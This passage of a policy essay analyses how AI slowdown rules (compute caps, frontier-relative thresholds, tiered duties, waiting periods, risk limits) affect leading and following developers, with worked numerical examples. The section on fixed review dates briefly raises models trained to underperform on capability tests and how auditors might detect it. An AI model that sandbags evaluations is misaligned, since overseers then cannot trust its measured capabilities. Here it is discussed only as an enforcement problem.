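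Trying to get the most out of the controls could also delay a deal that both sides would prefer to no deal. Each side wants the shared benefits of cooperation but also the best terms for itself, an idea that Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* attributes to the economist Thomas Schelling. Lifland wants to pause and negotiate first, and would try to slow China down only if the talks failed. That order might look less like containment, but pausing during the talks would use up some of the American lead.

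The United States could also offer to relax the controls in exchange for a slowdown it could verify. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked roughly this way, since a country could escape them by joining. Controls that stay in place whatever China does may slow it down but give it no reason to cooperate.

The main objection is that chips are hard to take back. If the United States sold China 500,000 advanced chips and the agreement collapsed a year later, China would keep the chips. A bad bargain could erase much of the American advantage in compute. Renting out access to chips is less risky because the owner can cut it off the day the agreement fails, although the customer keeps whatever it has already trained. The November rules restrict this kind of access, but Washington could offer it again, under supervision, as part of a deal.

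## Designs meant to leave relative position unchanged

Governments and companies would accept a slowdown more easily if it left their relative positions unchanged. Whether it does depends on choices that look like drafting details. A compute cap is the clearest case, because the same 20% limit can preserve the leader's advantage in research speed or nearly erase it, depending on how the cap is written.

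### Four versions of one cap

Suppose again that the leader has 350 units of compute and the follower has 100. Both spend 65% on capabilities research, about the same share as Dean and Larsen's made-up company. Research speed grows as the square root of the compute spent on it, which is close to the relation Parrack uses.

| Rule | Leader's research compute | Follower's research compute | Leader's research speed (follower = 1) | Leader's other compute (follower = 1) |
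|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 227.5 | 65 | 1.87 | 3.5 |
| 20% cap on both | 70 | 20 | 1.87 | 3.5 |
| 50 units each | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 6 |
| 20% cap on the leader only | 70 | 65 | 1.04 | 8 |

If a 20% cap applies to both the leader and the follower, each does research at about 55% of its former speed, and the leader remains 1.87 times as fast as the follower. An equal absolute cap makes their speeds equal. If the 20% cap applies only to the leader, the leader loses almost all of its speed advantage. At a 15% cap, for which Dean and Larsen forecast a year's delay, the leader would be slower than an exempt follower.

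The leader's advantage in compute for everything else changes in the opposite direction. When a cap applies only to the leader, the leader has eight times as much of this compute as the follower.

Anyone who promises a neutral rule therefore has to say which measure of relative position it leaves unchanged. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compares the mood among AI developers in August to a caution flag in Formula 1, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and nobody may overtake. The safety car preserves the order of the cars but not the gaps, because the field bunches up behind it. Formula 1 also has a virtual safety car, which mostly preserves the gaps by making all drivers slow down wherever they are. An absolute cap resembles the safety car, and a percentage cap the virtual one.

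How much an exemption weakens the leader's position depends on who gets it. The exempt follower in the table does research at 96% of the capped leader's speed. An exempt entrant with one unit of compute would reach only 12%, even if it used all its compute for research. Lawmakers can therefore exempt entrants with almost no effect on the leader's position, but exempting a close follower removes most of the leader's lead in speed.

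A limit can also affect developers unevenly because of what it measures. Under the AI Futures Project's 70% minimum for outside customers, the leader would need customers for 245 units. If the follower had customers for only 30, it could run about 43 units and would have to leave the other 57 idle. A 20% cap on research would let it use those 57 for safety work, so a cap restricts developers that have not yet found many customers less than a customer minimum does.

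Cheating can also make an even cap uneven. If the leader passed off 6% of its compute as something other than capabilities research, it would have 91 research units against an honest follower's 20 and would do research 2.1 times as fast. Dean and Larsen are especially worried about misclassified projects and research on outside compute, because both can happen without anyone intending to deceive. They want companies to state explicitly that they are doing neither.

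### Thresholds that rise with the frontier

In October, Sacks criticised Anthropic's draft bill, which classifies models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A frontier-relative threshold would meet this objection because, by Kumar and Manning's forecast, it would cover a roughly constant number of models each year.

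Such a threshold helps followers and entrants, but the leader can partly control it. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. If that run took 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is 10^26, and the law covers the leader's mid-sized model, trained with 2 × 10^26. If the leader then trains a single model with 3 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26, and the law would not cover another model trained with 2 × 10^26.

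Developers can also exploit unclear rules about what to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes standards that would reduce such gaming without discouraging precautions. For example, if safety training counts towards the total, a developer that has used 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP might skip another 5 × 10^24 FLOP of safety training to stay below 10^26 FLOP.

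*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that neither a moving threshold nor a fixed one captures the gains from letting a model reason for longer when it answers.

The main safety drawback of a threshold that rises with the frontier is that models below it can still be dangerous. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help an amateur make a biological weapon, an equally capable model will be just as dangerous next year, when the threshold may have risen to 4 × 10^26 FLOP. A fixed limit on specific dangerous abilities would cover that model, but would also bring back some of the burden on followers.

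Even limits on abilities can be relative. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains that developers' current thresholds for biological risk depend on how much a model helps a non-expert beyond what other resources provide. If those resources include open-weight models, a follower could stay below the threshold with a model that would have exceeded it a year earlier.

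### Duties that grow with size

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, divides developers into frontier, large and very large tiers. Hashim reports in *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* that all of them would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. The larger ones would also have to follow a published safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. Restrepo (2026) suggests in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the bill could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI.

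More tiers mean smaller jumps in cost. In the earlier example, a firm that crossed the $500 million line took on a duty that cost $5 million, and it needed $25 million in extra sales to recover that. If lawmakers split the duty into five steps of $1 million, a firm would need only $5 million in extra sales to recover each one. A fee can rise even more smoothly. At 1% of revenue above $500 million, a firm with $501 million would pay $10,000, and one with $1 billion would pay the full $5 million. Audits are harder to divide, because auditing a small fraction of a safety framework is not useful.

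Graded duties mainly protect small firms from large ones. They do little to change competition between a leader and a follower when both are in the top tier. If the tiers depend on AI revenue, a company that sells AI inside other products could report some of that income as ordinary software sales. Such tiers also weaken safety, because developers with little revenue can build very capable models and still face lighter duties.

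### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large developers as organisations, whatever models they build. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. That would include a laboratory with rich investors and no revenue. They think five to ten American firms are building frontier systems. Anthropic's framework later combined the same $1 billion figure with a compute threshold.

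They object to regulating by model mainly because training compute has become a poor guide to capability. Shortly after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, OpenAI released o1, which reasons before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The small model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

Lawmakers would also have to decide how to count compute when developers use one model to generate training data for another, or when a training run fails and restarts. They would have to decide whether the law should cover a small model built with a more efficient design that a regulated model produced. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer such questions, but states might answer them differently, and companies could exploit the answers.

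A rule for companies can also address dangers that don't come from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important research method, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its security. Two of its models might be dangerous only in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure of internal controls can make a safe product risky overnight. They suggest regular disclosures, which would spare officials from deciding when an updated model counts as a new one.

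This design would treat large companies alike whether or not they lead. An incumbent that spent $10 billion a year would have the same duties as a leader that spent $20 billion, so the rule would hardly affect their relative position. But it would favour efficient followers, because a developer that nearly matched the leader for $900 million, perhaps by distilling the leader's models, would have no duties.

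Companies might try to avoid the rule by dividing their research spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat businesses under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. Evasion would be less obvious if a developer kept its own budget down by buying research from an independent laboratory.

A spending threshold can also become outdated as budgets grow. A developer that spends $250 million a year and doubles its budget annually reaches $1 billion in two years. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that lawmakers would need to update a spending threshold less often than a compute threshold, because companies change more slowly than models. Setting the threshold at a fraction of the largest research budget would further reduce the need for updates.

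They acknowledge that if models well behind the frontier became able to help people build biological weapons, a law for the biggest spenders would miss many of those models, and they admit they have no very good answer. They recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient, partly with the help of frontier models.

### Sharing the cost of tests

Fixed costs are the main disadvantage small developers face, so the most direct remedy is to share some of those costs. Suppose a good set of tests costs $5 million to design and $500,000 to run on each developer's models. Six developers working separately would spend $33 million. If they shared one design, they would spend $8 million in total. If the government paid for the design, each developer would pay $500,000.

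The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed OpenAI's plan and found that most of what the system would need, including ways to measure risk and institutions to assess it, does not exist yet. The institute expects much of the work to fall to policymakers.

Shared tests are easier to game, because every developer has a reason to train its models to pass the same known set. They can also miss the same flaws in every developer's models. If one testing team misses a certain flaw 20% of the time, adding an equally good, independent team would reduce the chance that the flaw goes undetected to 4%. Relying on one public team saves money but gives up that protection.

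The AI Futures Project suggests using several outside assessors and averaging their estimates, with the same weights for every company. No developer could then gain by choosing a lenient assessor. Small developers would need help with the cost, since each assessor would want almost as much access as an employee has.

### What makes a waiting period equal

Whether a 60-day wait for everyone is neutral depends on which models each developer may use in the meantime. elifland and romeo define a deployment lag in two ways. Under the first, a developer may use any model that is old enough. Under the second, it may use only models no more capable than its own from that long ago.

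A 60-day delay can erase or preserve the leader's advantage in research tools, depending on how the rule is written. Suppose the leader is 93 days ahead and releases each model as soon as it is finished. If the rule restricts models only by age, the follower can rent the leader's 60-day-old model, provided the leader's terms of service allow it. That model is still 33 days ahead of anything the follower has built, and the leader's own researchers can use nothing better. If the rule instead limits each developer to the level of its own older models, the leader's researchers keep tools 93 days ahead of the follower's.

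A freeze, which forbids using any model above a fixed level for AI research, helps followers more because the leader stops at the limit while followers catch up.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed common limits that are similar in this respect. They are based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and developers would commit not to cross them until they could understand and monitor AI better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), the AI Futures researchers call a simple version good but weaker than other pacing proposals. They point out that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. The limit also doesn't cover progress after pretraining, so a developer with better methods at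 that stage could still pull ahead.

Hidden compute threatens all of these rules. Lifland argues that a company can evade almost every restriction on research by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors effectively. A waiting period therefore needs much the same audits as a compute cap.

Equal waits also have a safety drawback, because they delay a careful developer's model for as long as a careless one's. Unless the rule exempts safety research, the people studying how to control AI must use older models too. The AI Futures Project would ideally allow such exemptions, but would drop them if they made the rule too easy to game.

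### Standards bodies that small firms can influence

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could be more neutral if other developers had a real say in it. Setting neutral fees would be easier. A $30 million budget split equally among ten members would cost each $3 million, or 15% of revenue for a company that earns $20 million. If members instead paid in proportion to revenue, and together earned $150 billion, the same company would pay $4,000.

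Voting rules are harder to design. If each member has one vote, large companies can recruit friendly small ones to join, much as the steel-conduit makers recruited voters in 1980. If members get votes in proportion to their fees, the leaders control the result. Requiring a majority of independent experts as well as a majority of members would make both kinds of control harder. Publishing the standards and letting developers appeal to a public agency would help firms that lose a vote.

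Opening the body to followers can create the opposite bias. Suppose seven of ten members are below the threshold for a strict test. They could vote for the test without having to take it, and it would delay only the other three. Members near the threshold might instead prefer weak standards, because they expect to need certificates soon. Broad membership makes the rules more acceptable to small firms but does not guarantee safer rules.

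### Paying followers, or giving them access

Followers may accept unequal limits if they get something in return, as China and India did once the Montreal Protocol had a fund. Safety research is probably the least dangerous thing an AI leader can share. Companies could meet the AI Futures Project's 25% minimum for published safety research by doing the research themselves or by donating compute to outside safety organisations. In the cap example, this minimum would take 87.5 units of compute from the leader and 25 from the follower, and the follower would gain access to work that used 3.5 times as much compute as its own contribution.

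Publication also gives companies less reason to abuse the rule. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety work would pay the full cost but have to share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the results less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5% and let auditors approve some redactions.

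Sharing can speed up followers in ways that make AI more dangerous. In its forecast, the AI Futures Project assumes that spending 25% of compute on safety would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% directly on capabilities research. That would double the 5% its plan leaves for such research. Foreign developers could read the published work too, unless the rules kept it among participants.

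There would also be more developers to watch. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) note in *Mapping AI Policy* that measures that decentralise AI may make enforcement harder. If each frontier developer needs ten resident evaluators, three developers need 30 and twenty need 200. Cash or subsidised testing would help followers with less risk of spreading dangerous methods, although followers could also spend the money on chips.

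### Reviews on a fixed date

No design will stay neutral for long if the developers' positions change. A law could require officials to recalculate its thresholds and caps every six months, based on measurements of each company's best model. These would have to include unreleased models. Otherwise, if the rule loosened the cap when followers came close, the leader could get a looser cap by keeping its best model private.

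Companies might also train their models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving a model extra training on the relevant tasks and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of deception.

Predictable start and end dates also create risks. A company that knows a cap begins in July can generate training data before then and use it during the cap. When a 20% cap ends, each developer could move all its compute into research, which would then go 2.24 times as fast as under the cap. The leader would keep its relative advantage, but everyone would speed up on the same day. Raising the cap by a few percentage points at a time would avoid this jump.

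Frequent changes may not be worth much anyway. In Gan's model, committing to fixed shares of compute before anyone knows how well safety research works loses little, unless that research also advances capabilities. But the model has only one laboratory, so it leaves out the possibility of rivals overtaking each other, which is the most important reason for a review here.

### When the leader is the most dangerous

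Neutrality can conflict with safety because the developer with the most capable models may also pose the greatest risk. Suppose the leader's research carries a 3% chance of catastrophe each month and the follower's 0.5%, and that each risk falls in proportion to research compute. A monthly limit of 1% per company would make the leader cut its research compute by two thirds but would not restrict the follower. The combined risk would fall from about 3.5% a month to about 1.5%, but the leader's research speed would fall from 1.87 times the follower's to 1.08 times.

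A neutral rule would have to cut both companies' research compute by 57% to reduce risk by the same amount. Only a seventh of that reduction would come from cutting the follower's research, which is fairly harmless. If the follower refused to give up more than a third of its compute, the rule could cut both companies by only a third, leaving the combined risk at 2.3%.

The AI Futures Project made much the same argument in August. Its best guess at the ideal rule was a limit on each company's risk, perhaps 1% a month on average. The project called the 1% figure "enormously high" even while proposing it, because three companies at that limit would reach a total risk of about 40% in 17 months. It argued that a fixed cap on research compute gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, whereas a limit on risk would slow companies when the danger was greatest and reward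 them for choosing safer but less efficient methods.

IFP, an American think tank, proposes that officials specify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would then have incentives to move resources into making AI research safer or into spreading AI's existing benefits. The leader would normally cross each threshold first, so it would slow down first.

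A follower can pose more risk than the leader, though. A follower with poor security, or one that publishes the weights of a dangerous model, could exceed a risk limit that a careful leader met. A rule that accurately tracked risk would then help the leader.

Assessors would struggle to be accurate, because they would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Companies would press them for low figures, and a government could press them to give a high figure to a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project points out that a compute limit applies equally to all frontier companies, and that violations are easier to prove. By December, Lifland preferred compute caps to Amodei's plan to block models whose safety had not kept pace with their capabilities.

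### A rule that nobody accepts

The best reply to the case for targeting is that a neutral rule may be more likely to be adopted, and a rule reduces risk only if it is adopted. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% without a rule. A neutral rule would lower it to 12% and has a 60% chance of adoption, while a targeted rule would lower it to 8% but has only a 20% chance. The expected risk is 15.2% if lawmakers pursue the neutral rule and 17.6% if they pursue the targeted one. The targeted rule is the better choice only if its chance of adoption is above 40%.

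Although these probabilities are invented, the political difficulty is real. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for Amodei's proposals. The proposals include both a waiting period and powers to block dangerous models, so the reception doesn't show which kind of rule companies or legislators would rather accept.

The reply is strongest for voluntary pacts and treaties, which need the consent of those they bind. Congress can pass a law without Anthropic's or OpenAI's permission, although it may listen to their lobbyists. It can impose a rule that slows the leading American company most, but it can't make China agree to such a rule.

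A rule can also win consent without being perfectly neutral. In the earlier example of a race, the leader would accept a fall in its chance of winning from 70% to about 62% in return for halving the risk of disaster. Negotiators could therefore set stricter limits on the leader's most dangerous work.
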